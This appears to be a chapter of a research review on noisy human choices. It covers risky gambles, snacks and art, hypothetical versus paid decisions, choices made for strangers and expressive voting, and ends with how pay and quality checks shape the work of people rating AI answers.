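Decision time is therefore an ambiguous sign of how much someone cares. People can choose slowly because they demand a lot of evidence or because they see little difference between the options. The Nairobi students' extra 19 seconds could have either cause. In the first of Allais's choices, the larger prizes raised the share choosing A from 15% to 56%, so the typical student probably found the two options much closer than with the smaller prizes.

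## Small and large values compared: gambles, snacks and pictures

Choices can also become more or less noisy because the options are worth more, even with no bonus for accuracy or penalty for taking longer. The effect depends on whether the noise stays the same size or grows in proportion to the values.

Suppose a person values two gambles at $10 and $12 and has a sensitivity parameter λ of 0.2 per dollar. In the logit formula, the $2 gap makes λΔu equal 0.4, so she picks the better gamble 60% of the time. A rule based on ratios can give the same 60%, for example if the log-odds are 2.19 times the logarithm of 12/10. The table shows how often she picks the better gamble under each rule when both gambles become more valuable.

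| Value of the two gambles | Gap | Fixed λ of 0.2 per dollar | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $12 | $2 | 60% | 60% |
| $100 and $120 | $20 | 98% | 60% |
| $100 and $102 | $2 | 60% | 51% |

Both values rise tenfold in the second row and by $90 in the third. The ratio rule predicted choices well when researchers multiplied both values, but when they added the same amount to both, choices often became more accurate, which neither rule predicts.

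### Sums of money judged like clouds of dots

The ratio rule comes from research on perception. People who glance at two clouds of dots without counting can tell 10 from 12 about as well as 100 from 120, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that people often judge sums of money the same way, even when they read them as numerals. Their model covers a choice between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing.

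The person forms a noisy impression of each sum on a logarithmic scale. The impression of X is x = ln X + error, and that of C is c = ln C + error. Both errors have standard deviation ν and vary from one choice to the next. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of a given size corresponds to the same percentage error in dollars for any sum. With ν = 0.2, a sum typically seems about 20% too large or too small.

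The person then allows for this imprecision. A sum that seems unusually large is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, so the best guess lies closer to the typical sum. If the logarithms of the sums on offer have a standard deviation of σ, the best guess of X is exp(α + βx), where α is a constant and

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

β is 1 for someone with perfect perception and falls toward zero as the impressions get noisier.

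Finally, the person takes the gamble if p times the best guess of X is more than the best guess of C. After taking logarithms, α cancels and the condition becomes x − c > ln(1/p)/β. The difference x − c varies around ln(X/C) with a variance of 2ν², which gives

P(gamble) = Φ([ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/β] / (√2 ν))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logit curve. X and C enter the formula only as a ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves the probability unchanged.

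For example, with σ = 0.35 and ν = 0.2, a person in the model chooses between a sure $11.10 and a 58% chance of winning a prize. The two options have the same average payout when the prize is $19.14. The person takes the gamble only 46% of the time when the prize is $22.20, and 69% of the time when it is $26.40. Doubling all the dollar amounts doesn't change these percentages.

The person in this example cares only about the average payout but looks cautious. They perceive large sums as closer to the typical sum than they really are, which shrinks the prize relative to the sure amount. The prize has to reach about $23 before they take the gamble half the time if ν = 0.2, and about $39 if ν = 0.4. So the noisier a person's perception of money, the more risk averse they seem.

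This would explain why people are cautious even about tiny sums. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, participants could pay 5 cents for a 50% chance of a prize. One participant accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents, although 10 cents would have made the bet fair. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if this caution came from extra money being worth less to people the more they have, the same person would also turn down extremely favorable bets for larger sums.

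### One curve for six sizes of prize

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a gamble, for real money. The gamble always had a 58% chance of winning. The sure amount was $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70, $22.20 or $31.40, each about 1.41 times the one before. The prize was between one and four times the sure amount, so it could reach about $126. Each combination came up several times, in random order. The researchers avoided round numbers and a 50% chance to get intuitive judgments rather than mental arithmetic.

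For each of six sure amounts, they plotted how often the students took the gamble as the prize rose. The curves are separate when plotted against the prize in dollars but nearly coincide when plotted against the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts.

Khaw and colleagues then compared a single two-parameter curve with six separate curves, which have twelve parameters in total. With all the students pooled, the data favored the single curve by a factor of more than 400,000 after a penalty for extra parameters. The separate curves were slightly better at predicting held-back choices, mainly because of one student whose choices did not follow the ratio.

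When the researchers fitted each student individually, the evidence favored the single curve for 19 of the 20. But that comparison overstates the support for the ratio model, because twelve parameters per student are too many for the data, and the separate curves predicted held-back choices very badly.

If anything, the students' choices were noisier when the sums were largest. The curve for the largest sure amount, $31.40, was flatter than the others, which means students responded less to the ratio, and they took good gambles less often than the model predicts. This curve is less certain because fewer students saw these choices. Khaw and colleagues suggest that students may not have expected an experiment to offer more than $50, and so discounted the largest prizes too much.

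Khaw and colleagues also fitted the standard alternative, a random-utility model in which the noise has a constant size and each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Like the ratio model, it has two parameters. Even in the comparison most favorable to it, the data favored the ratio model by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This is strong evidence against a λ that stays fixed in units of utility, at least for gambles of this kind.

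The single curve is weaker evidence that the noise comes from perception. In the choice rule that Holt and Laury used, with utility equal to money raised to a power s, the log-odds of taking the gamble are [ln p + s ln(X/C)]/μ. The amounts again matter only through their ratio, so the rule predicts a single curve even if people perceive the numbers accurately.

In Holt and Laury's rule, a person's noise μ and attitude to risk s are independent, while in Khaw and colleagues' model, noisier people should look more cautious. Among the 19 students whose choices fitted a single curve reasonably well, the noisier ones were generally more cautious. This link could partly be an artifact, because it is hard to estimate the prize at which people are indifferent when their choices barely depend on it.

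Khaw and colleagues also cite a replication by Garcia and colleagues that avoids much of this problem. People who were worse at comparing clouds of dots chose more randomly between lotteries and were more cautious. If this is right, part of the difference in consistency between two people comes from how precisely they handle quantities, not from how much they care about the money.

Khaw and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio model has limits. People don't pick $20 over $22 when both are certain, because the problem is simple enough for them to compare the numbers exactly. Holt and Laury's participants also became more cautious as real prizes rose into the hundreds of dollars, which the ratio model alone doesn't predict.

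The same researchers, Khaw, Li and Woodford, found that the size of the stakes does matter in a different task. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, they asked people how much they would pay for a lottery. The premium people required for taking a risk, measured relative to the stakes, changed systematically with the size of the stakes and could even reverse. The same basic idea may explain this. In a choice between a prize and a sure amount, the pull toward typical sums affects both in the same way and cancels out. When a person names a price, only the prize can be misjudged, so small prizes may seem too large and large ones too small.

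### Snacks, abstract art and colored squares

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, asked whether people find it harder to choose between two valuable options than between two less valuable ones when each pair differs in value by the same amount. They ran three studies with students at Ohio State University, who each made 270 choices.

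In the first study, 44 people rated 144 snack foods from 0 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. Both snacks in a pair came from the same third of the scale, so people liked both a little, both moderately or both a lot. In the second study, 50 people did the same with abstract pictures. Participants got no bonus for accuracy, but at the end they could receive a snack they had chosen or a button printed with a picture they had chosen.

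Ratings are an imperfect measure of value, because the step from 8 to 9 on a person's scale may be larger than the step from 2 to 3. The third study avoided this problem. Its 70 participants learned the values of 12 colors, which ranged from 1 to 12 points, and then chose between two sets of six colored squares. They earned the points in the set they chose, and the researchers converted those points into cash.

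To change the overall value, Shevlin and colleagues added 4 points to every square or subtracted 4. For example, a choice between 33 and 42 points became a choice between 57 and 66, or between 9 and 18. The gap is always 9 points, but the better set is worth twice as much in the low-value version and only 16% more in the high-value version. If only the ratio mattered, the low-value choices should have been the easiest.

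Instead, high-value choices were the fastest in all three studies, and people generally made them more accurately. The table gives the p-values for comparisons between value levels at the same gap size.

| | Snacks (44 people) | Art (50 people) | Colors (70 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value choices faster than middle-value | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| High-value choices more accurate than middle-value | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.097 |
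| Middle-value choices more accurate than low-value | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.026 |

For snacks and pictures, a choice counts as "accurate" if people chose the item they had rated higher, so accuracy measures consistency with their own ratings. Only the color study measures accuracy against an outside standard. In that study, accuracy rose significantly across the whole range of values (p = 0.004), but the advantage of high-value over middle-value choices did not reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

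### Faster evidence or more caution

People may choose better because they see the difference between the options more clearly or because they take more care, and accuracy alone does not show which. Shevlin and colleagues separated these explanations with the drift-diffusion model, which describes the running tally of evidence discussed in the studies of decision time. The tally's average speed, called the drift rate, shows how clearly people see the difference, and the distance between its two limits, called the boundary separation, shows how careful they are.

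A higher drift rate and wider boundaries can produce the same accuracy, but a higher drift rate makes choices faster and wider boundaries make them slower. Suppose that the drift rate is 0.5, the boundaries are 2 apart and the random steps have a standard size. The person picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. Raising the drift rate to 0.75 increases accuracy to 82% and cuts the average time to 0.85 seconds. Keeping the drift rate at 0.5 and moving the boundaries 3 apart also increases accuracy to 82%, but the average time rises to 1.9 seconds.

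High-value choices were both faster and more accurate, so in Shevlin and colleagues' model the improvement comes mainly from the drift rate, the speed at which the tally of evidence moves toward one option. In all three studies, it was at least 99% probable that a given difference in value moved the tally faster in high-value choices than in middle-value ones. The evidence that it moved the tally faster in middle-value choices than in low-value ones was strong only in the color study.

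The fitted model also put the boundaries closer together for high-value choices, which would mean that people were less careful about them. Shevlin and colleagues think this is probably an artifact. People normally set their level of caution before a choice appears, and these blocks mixed low-, middle- and high-value choices. The model also left out where people were looking, and that omission could create the same pattern.

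### What happened when people knew that valuable options were coming

In half of the blocks, people learned in advance which third of the value range the next 15 choices would come from. This tested whether people choose quickly between two good options because they think the choice hardly matters.

*Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* (Pirrone, Wen and Li, 2018) describes a speed-value trade-off. Outside the laboratory, people receive the value of what they choose rather than a reward for being right, and deliberating for longer can leave them worse off. When both options are good, it can make sense to pick one quickly and accept an occasional small mistake. By this reasoning, people should choose faster when told in advance that good options are coming.

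The warnings generally made people faster, but slowed them on high-value choices relative to middle-value ones. This relative slowing was clear in the art study (p = 0.003) and marginal with snacks (p = 0.087) and colors (p = 0.057). In the drift-diffusion model, it is explained by wider boundaries, which means people were more cautious. But the extra caution did not reliably make them more accurate.

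People therefore seem to treat a choice between two valuable things as more important, even when they would lose no more by choosing wrongly than they would between two less valuable things. Their caution would suggest that they cared more about the choice, but the gain in accuracy from the warning would show no consistent pattern.

### Pirrone and Tsetsos's criticism

Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022), in *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*, disputed the claim that people become more sensitive to value as it rises. According to *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, by Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, the objection is that people may be more motivated to choose well between valuable options, which may make up for perceiving the differences less clearly. The objection adds that the experiments may have created this motivation, because the blocks with warnings made people unusually aware of how valuable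 the options were and gave them more exposure to high-value items.

In their reply, Shevlin and colleagues accept that valuing an option and deciding between options are separate processes. They say they studied behavior, and that greater sensitivity and greater motivation would produce the same behavior. They also think "motivation" explains little by itself, because people gained as much from a correct choice in low-value trials as in high-value ones.

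Two results address the point about blocks. Participants spent slightly less total time on high-value choices (210 seconds on average) than on middle-value (216) or low-value ones (222). In a follow-up, 52 people did the color task with the value levels mixed together and no advance warnings. They were again faster (p < 0.001) and more accurate (p = 0.027) when the values were higher.

The follow-up is good evidence against the claim that blocks caused the effect. It doesn't rule out greater motivation, which people could feel as soon as they saw high-value colors. People may choose more consistently because they are more motivated or because they see the difference more clearly. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting choices, but consistency is evidence of how much someone cares only if it comes from motivation.

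### Forty datasets

Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalyzed 40 datasets, including five from Shevlin and colleagues, in which people chose between two options at their own pace. They confirmed that people choose faster when both options are more valuable, except when the options are numbers. They found no consistent effect on accuracy, except that people judged brightness less accurately when both options were brighter.

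In the 21 datasets about preferences, such as those for snacks and pictures, the average effect of overall value on accuracy was slightly positive but not significant (p = 0.289). The art study had the largest positive effect of all 40 datasets. If a person had a 75% chance of choosing the higher-rated picture, raising the overall value by one standard deviation would increase that chance only to about 79%, compared with 78% in the color study and 76% in the snack study.

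Pirrone and colleagues found that people also chose faster between two equally valuable options when both were worth more. Greater sensitivity to differences in value can't explain this, because the options didn't differ in value. So people probably speed up at least partly for another reason.

Pirrone and colleagues also simulated a related model in which people require less evidence the longer they deliberate. Its high-value choices were faster, and they were more accurate under some settings and less accurate under others. This could explain why the effect on accuracy varies so much between experiments, but they call the result preliminary.

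### Differences in design that could explain the conflict

Khaw and colleagues multiplied all the sums, so the gap between the options grew too, while Shevlin and colleagues kept the gap the same. This explains why the experiments look different but does not reconcile them. If people's errors in judging value were always proportional to that value, accuracy in the color study should have fallen clearly as the values rose.

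How the values were shown may matter more. In Khaw and colleagues' study, students read sums as numerals, while Shevlin and colleagues' participants saw foods, pictures and colors. Shevlin and colleagues also ran a lottery task with written amounts and did not find the high-value advantage there. In Pirrone and colleagues' reanalysis of that task, people became less accurate (p < 0.001) but no faster as the values rose. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the seven datasets that used numbers, rose in one and did not change significantly in four.

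Shevlin and colleagues suggest that larger numbers may take longer to process, or that people notice a large number early and become more careful. But each of their lotteries had four prizes and four probabilities, so people may have relied on rules of thumb. Proportional error remains when people see pictures instead of numerals. Garcia and colleagues ran a version of Khaw and colleagues' task that showed the sums as arrays of euro coins. Choices followed similar curves to those for numerals, but with more noise.

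The range of values could also matter. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Frydman and Jin, in which people told numbers apart more reliably when the numbers varied over a smaller range. Shevlin and colleagues' warnings also narrowed the range people expected, and in middle-value choices a given difference in value then had a stronger effect on the drift rate. A person's λ may therefore depend on what else they have recently seen or expect to see. Neither team gave the same people the same values both as numerals and as learned colors. Doing so would separate the effect of format from those of risk and range.

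Both sets of results make it harder to compare gaps in value, because the comparison assumes that a person's sensitivity, λ, stays the same. Suppose someone picks the better of two low-value options 75% of the time, and does equally well with two options worth ten times as much. If λ is fixed, the two gaps in value are equal. If Khaw and colleagues are right, the gap between the high-value options is ten times larger. If sensitivity rises with value, as in the color study, that gap is smaller than the one between the low-value options.

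## Choices without consequences for the chooser: hypothetical questions and decisions for others

Raters seldom live with the answers they judge, and any consequences fall on people they will never meet. Experiments in which people make hypothetical choices or choose for a stranger therefore come closer to a rater's position than lotteries played for the chooser's own money. In Holt and Laury's lottery lists, large hypothetical prizes did not make people as cautious as large real ones did. This result concerns people's average answers, which can change without any change in noise.

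### Some money now or more money later

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, compared paid and unpaid answers to questions about patience. Each person made 20 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, ten between today and a month from now and ten between one month and seven months from now. In the laboratory the sooner sum was always €10, and the later sum rose from €10 to €16. The number of times a person chose to wait measures their patience.

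The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three payment conditions. In the first, everyone received the outcome of one of their 20 choices, drawn at random, on the date they had chosen. In the second, each person had a one-in-ten chance of this, and in the third, the choices were hypothetical. The laboratory study had 120 students in Seville, and the field study had 721 people in villages in northern Nigeria. An online study had 637 people but no guaranteed-payment condition, so it cannot show whether guaranteed payment makes choices less noisy.

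On average, unpaid people in Seville and Nigeria were about as patient as people who were sure to be paid. The Nigerian sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations. The groups in Seville had only about 40 people each, so for some measures a difference of that size is still possible.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues also tested Camerer and Hogarth's suggestion that payment narrows the spread of answers without moving the average. They used a one-tailed test, which here checks only whether the spread is smaller when payment is certain. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of times, out of ten, that people chose to wait.

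| | All paid | One in ten paid | None paid | p-value, all against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seville, today or one month | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.20 | 0.88 |
| Seville, one month or seven | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| Nigeria, today or one month | 3.82 | 4.00 | 3.87 | 0.41 |
| Nigeria, one month or seven | 2.89 | 3.69 | 3.48 | 0.002 |

In Seville, the paid students' answers were more spread out than the unpaid students', the opposite of the prediction. A one-tailed test can't detect a difference in that direction, but the difference wouldn't have been significant in a two-tailed test either. In Nigeria, payment made no difference to the spread for choices involving today. For more distant choices, the standard deviation was about 21% larger for unpaid answers than for paid ones, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe as noisier decision-making. By their calculation, a researcher using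 unpaid answers would need almost 50% more people to get equally precise estimates.

But this is the spread across people, each of whom answered every question once, so it mixes noise with real differences in patience. It also depends on the average here, because about 80% of the Nigerian participants never chose to wait in the distant choices, and the spread came mostly from the minority who did. Paid participants chose to wait about 1.4 times on average and unpaid participants about 1.75 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone either always waits or never does. That difference alone would then raise the standard deviation by about 10%, or half of the observed increase, even though everyone is perfectly consistent.

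Switching back and forth within a list is a clearer sign of noise, but only about 1% to 3% of people did this in each study. In Nigeria, the interviewers who read the questions aloud had been trained to avoid such inconsistencies, so payment could do little to reduce them.

In Nigeria, a one-in-ten chance of payment made people more patient in the distant choices than certain payment did (p = 0.04), and the spread was slightly larger than when nobody was paid. If people simply took more care as their expected earnings rose, the spread should have been between its values under certain payment and no payment.

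Brañas-Garza and colleagues consider the debate over hypothetical questions about patience settled. Their evidence supports this for average answers but is much weaker for how noisy the answers are. They also warn against extending the result to choices about risk or other people's welfare.

### How noise can look like a biased answer

Most research on unpaid choices concerns hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects definitions of the term, most of which describe a gap between the values people state and the values they reveal when they have to pay. This gap can exist without any noise. If ten people would each pay $10 for something but all say $15 when the question is hypothetical, their answers are biased but perfectly consistent. Answers can also be noisy without being biased on average, as when half of the people say $5 and half say $15.

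When people answer yes or no, however, noise can look like bias. Suppose 10% of people buy a product at a high price when they have to pay for it. If hypothetical questions halve their sensitivity parameter but leave their preferences unchanged, the logit formula predicts that 25% will say yes. A researcher who tested only that price would conclude that people exaggerate how much they value the product. At a low price that 90% would really pay, the same extra noise would reduce the share to 75%, and the researcher would conclude that people understate its value. True exaggeration would raise both shares, so testing several prices helps to separate the two explanations.

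The most common summary of purchase choices also hides noise. Researchers estimate how much each feature of a product and each unit of price influences choices, then divide one by the other to get the amount people would pay for the feature. Both estimates contain λ, which cancels out:

willingness to pay = λβ(feature) / λβ(price) = β(feature) / β(price)

Here β is the weight a person gives to the feature or to the price. Two groups could have the same willingness to pay for organic apples even if one of them chooses almost at random.

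### Buying apples with and without paying

Mørkbak, Olsen and Campbell (2014), in *Behavioral implications of providing real incentives in stated choice experiments*, estimated the noise separately. They recruited 106 people in Copenhagen and asked each to choose among three bags of apples 12 times. Two of the bags varied in price, color, taste, origin and whether the apples were organic, while the third was always a cheap, basic bag. The choices were hypothetical for 36 people. The other 70 received a voucher for 45 Danish kroner (about €6). At the end, they had to use it to buy the apples they had chosen in one of the 12 rounds, and they kept the change.

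The researchers estimated that λ was 1.07 times as large in the paid group, which implies that the noise had about 13% less variance. The standard error was 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from roughly half the variance to 70% more, so the result is consistent with no effect or with a large effect in either direction.

The estimate also assumes that the two groups had the same preferences, since otherwise a difference in λ can't be told apart from a difference in utility. Mørkbak and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it at the 5% level. Their estimates for each group suggest why, since the weights didn't all grow by the same factor, as they would if payment only reduced noise.

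| Feature | Weight, hypothetical | Weight, paid | Paid divided by hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Grown locally in Denmark | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| Green | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Yellow | 1.84 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| Red | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Price, per krone | −0.053 | −0.036 | 0.67 |

The individual weights are imprecise, and the differences in willingness to pay they imply were not statistically significant. But the pattern looks more like people changed what they weighed than like they became more consistent overall. The paid group responded less to price, perhaps because they were spending a voucher they had just been given.

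Payment had a clearer effect on whether people took part properly. Four of the 36 people in the hypothetical group (11%) chose the basic bag every time and gave a reason the researchers classed as a protest, such as not having enough information. Only one of the 70 people in the paid group did so. The basic bag made up 12.5% of all choices in the hypothetical group and 5.7% in the paid group (p < 0.001). The noise estimate uses 30 people from the hypothetical group and 69 from the paid group, apparently after excluding the protesters, so it misses some of what payment changed.

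Response times give no sign that the paid group made more effort. The paid group averaged 273 seconds on the 12 choices and the hypothetical group 288 seconds, a difference well within chance. More people in the paid group also said they had ignored at least one feature of the apples, 75% compared with 60%. These reports did not always match people's choices. For example, 36% of the paid group said they had ignored price, but Mørkbak and colleagues inferred from the choices that only about 3% had.

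Most people know which kinds of apples they like, so they may choose consistently even when their choices have no consequences. The unpaid group had also read a text, common in such surveys, meant to discourage careless answers to hypothetical questions. Payment might matter more for an unfamiliar product and without such a text.

### Noise in weighing another person's interest

To make a choice that affects someone else, a person has to work out what the options involve and decide how much the other person's interest counts. Either step could be noisy. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tried to measure the two separately. He had 300 students each make 240 choices between taking a sum of money for themselves and giving a different sum to another participant. There were 48 pairs of sums, each shown five times, and one choice counted for real money.

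Half of the students saw plain amounts, such as €4.66 for themselves or €6.32 for the other person. The other half saw each amount as a sum to add up, such as €3.52 + €1.14. The sums made the amounts harder to judge without changing what anyone stood to gain.

In Witzig's model, a student with no noise takes the money when (1 − β) × own amount is greater than β × other's amount. Here β is the weight on the other person's interest, and it is 0.5 for someone who cares equally about both. Two kinds of noise are then added. The student perceives the ratio of the two amounts with an error of size ν₁, and judges their own willingness to give with an error of size ν₂. The probability of taking the money is

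P(take) = Φ([α ln(own/other) − ln(β/(1 − β))] / √(α²ν₁² + ν₂²))

A further term, for the ratio that students expect before they look, was estimated to be close to zero. Both kinds of noise increase the denominator and so make choices more random. Only ν₁ also lowers α, which reduces the influence of the amounts, as in Khaw and colleagues' model of lotteries. This difference makes it possible to estimate the two kinds of noise separately.

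| | Plain amounts | Sums to add up |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in perceiving the money (ν₁) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Noise in weighing the other's interest (ν₂) | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Took the money for themselves | 45.2% | 42.9% |

The sums raised the noise in perceiving the money but left the noise in weighing the other person's interest about the same. Even when the amounts are plain, perceiving the money accounts for an estimated 70% or so of the noise variance. Witzig also concludes that students were not certain of their own altruism, because ν₂ is above zero with a probability of 1. The model allows only positive values of ν₂, so that probability means little. The range of plausible values for plain amounts, 0.14 to 0.23, is better evidence because it lies well away from zero.

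The students who had to add up sums also looked more generous. To test whether this came from altruism, Witzig gave students the same numbers in a task with no other person involved, where they judged whether one number was larger than half of another. The students with sums again responded less to the amounts, and they less often chose the number that had been their own payment in the earlier task. So at least part of the apparent generosity probably came from misjudging numbers.

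The students were giving up their own money, so their choices had consequences for them. The experiment shows where noise can enter choices that affect someone else, but not whether people choose more noisily for others than for themselves.

### Gambling with a stranger's money

*Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* (Rigoli, Preller and Dolan, 2018) compared choices people made for themselves with choices they made for a stranger. Forty adults in London each made 600 choices between a sure sum and a 50% chance of twice as much. Half of the choices were for themselves, and half were for the next participant, whom they didn't know. One outcome from the choices for the stranger counted toward that person's pay, and none of them affected the chooser's.

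The gamble and the sure sum always had the same average payout, so neither choice was correct. Rigoli and colleagues instead measured how strongly the amount of money affected each person's choices. They ignored the direction of the effect because some people gamble more when the sums are large and others gamble less. The average strength was 0.51 for people's own money and 0.46 for the stranger's (p = 0.040). For someone who is undecided, an extra £1 in the sure sum would move the probability of choosing one option from 50% to about 62% with their own money and 61% with the stranger's.

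This small difference came entirely from people who cared less about sharing equally. After the task, participants rated how much they had wanted to divide the money equally between themselves and the other person. Among the 21 with lower ratings, the amounts influenced choices more when they chose for themselves (p = 0.002). Among the 18 with higher ratings, there was no difference. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about preferring social hierarchy to equality also showed a larger gap between the two kinds of choice.

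This is the most direct evidence that people choose more consistently when they care about the person affected. But a second measure of noise, how far each person's overall gambling rate was from the 50% that random choice would give, did not differ significantly between choices for oneself and choices for a stranger (p = 0.43). Rigoli and colleagues suggest that adjusting to the amount on every trial takes more motivation than settling on a general policy.

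Another explanation is that participants didn't know what the stranger would want. A person who likes to gamble only with small sums may not assume that others feel the same way, so their choices for a stranger may depend less on the amount. That would lower the measure even if they chose carefully. Rigoli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much this uncertainty contributed. A rater who has to guess what an unknown user wants is in a similar position.

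Participants also gambled more often with the stranger's money than with their own, 57% of the time compared with 48%. Most experiments on choosing for others measure this kind of change in the average choice, and they disagree about its direction. According to *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, some researchers found people more cautious for others, which they often attribute to a sense of responsibility. Others found people less cautious, which they sometimes attribute to a social norm that favors risk-taking.

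The direction also varies within individuals. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, about a third of people took more risk with another person's money than with their own, and about a third took less. Only 3% differed in the same direction in all three tasks, compared with the roughly 7% expected if each person's direction were random in every task.

In *Risk taking for oneself and others*, Vieider, Villegas-Palacio and colleagues studied people whose choices paid them and another person equally, so the choosers still had their own money at stake. Responsibility for the other person did not change how much they valued additional money, but it worsened a systematic error, their distortion of very small and very large probabilities.

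### Expressive choice

Someone whose choice has no consequences for them may still have reasons to choose one way. The political theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this argument about voting in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*. A shopper gets the product they pick, but a voter in a large election almost never decides the result, so voting against their own interests is very unlikely to make them worse off. Voters can therefore use their vote to express an attitude, such as generosity or loyalty, much as a fan cheers for a team without expecting to change the score.

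In symbols, let h be the chance that a person's vote decides the outcome, Δu how much better off they would be if A won, and Δe how much more satisfying it is to support A than B. In the logit formula, the log-odds of voting for A are then

λ(hΔu + Δe)

As h approaches zero, only Δe is left.

For example, suppose that a proposed tax to fund a charity would cost a voter $10, that voting for it gives her satisfaction worth $6, and that λ is 0.5 per dollar. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote against the tax 88% of the time. If her vote had one chance in a thousand of deciding, she would vote for the tax 95% of the time. She is more consistent when her vote hardly matters, but she usually votes the opposite way. With the same change in odds, a voter who gets no satisfaction from supporting either side would go from voting against the tax 99% of the time to voting almost at random.

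When a choice has no consequences for the chooser, it can be noisy if the person has no attitude to express, or steadily biased if they do.

Experiments on voting have given mixed results. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni reported in 2009 that people were less likely to vote selfishly when their vote was less likely to be decisive, as the theory predicts. In an experiment Jean-Robert Tyran published in 2004, people voted on whether to donate their money to charity. He found little support for the idea that voters approve donations because a single vote is unlikely to matter. They tended to approve when they expected others to.

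Mørkbak and colleagues tested a related idea in the apple experiment. They assumed that people like to see themselves as ethical, and that a hypothetical choice lets them do so for free. People should therefore overstate what they would pay for features that benefit others, such as organic or local production. For color and taste, which matter only to the person eating the apple, hypothetical and real choices should agree.

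The results did not support this prediction. The hypothetical group was willing to pay 11 kroner extra for organic apples and 22 for local ones, compared with 19 and 38 in the paid group. Neither difference was significant, and both went in the opposite direction. But the test was weak. Each paid choice had a one-in-twelve chance of counting and involved a voucher worth about €6, so appearing ethical cost little in that group too. People answered in group interviews, where the presence of others may have influenced both groups. Some may also have bought organic apples because they thought them healthier, which is a private benefit.

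Asking a rater the same question twice won't show whether she is expressing attitudes through her choices. Suppose she prefers the more cautious of two medical answers because choosing it makes her feel responsible, although she would want the franker one if she were the patient. She may be as consistent as a rater who always picks the longer answer. To detect such expressive choices, an experimenter would have to vary the chance that she receives the answer she picks and see whether her choices change.

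## People paid to compare AI answers

A rater usually earns the same fee whichever answer she picks, so her reasons to take care come from the terms of the job and her own interest in the work.

### What a rater can gain or lose

Some raters work for an hourly rate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, researchers hired people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid them $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. A true hourly wage gives raters no financial reason to hurry or to think hard.

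A fixed fee for a batch of work rewards speed. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each judged 3,600 AI answers for a $75 gift card, or about 2 cents per answer. The job took about six hours, so they spent about six seconds on each answer and earned about $12.50 an hour. A student who finished in four hours would have earned $18.75 an hour. The pressure to hurry is milder than in the Konstanz lottery experiment, where each second of thinking cost some students 10 cents or more, compared with 0.4 cents at $14 an hour.

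Pay can be much lower. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, cite a *Time* report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and abusive text for an OpenAI safety system.

Quality checks mostly catch raters who aren't reading. The memory researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and some pairs were identical as a check. These pairs got the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. But a rater can pass a check like this and still choose at random between two different answers of similar quality.

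Poor work can also cost a worker money. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, whoever posted a task can reject what a worker submits. The worker then earns nothing for it, and their approval rating, the share of their past work that clients accepted, goes down. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, describe the worker's problem as choosing a level of quality q to maximize

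U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay and b is the bonus, and each is multiplied by the worker's estimate of the chance of getting it. c(q) is the cost of producing work of quality q, which can be negative for someone who enjoys the task.

Higher pay can therefore improve work even when it comes with no conditions. If extra care cuts the chance of rejection by 10 percentage points, it is worth 5 cents on a 50-cent task and 15 cents on a $1.50 task.

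The formula implies weak incentives for a rater whose task is to report a preference. If nobody can tell a careful preference from a coin flip, neither probability depends on q, and only her own interest in the task gives her a reason to think. Clients can compare her verdicts with other raters' verdicts or with a set they have approved. But if she loses money when she disagrees, she has a reason to pick the answer she expects others to pick, even when she prefers the other one.

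### Experiments on pay and the quality of online work

Mason and Watts (2009) found in two experiments on MTurk that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. But a quota, which pays for finishing a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item.

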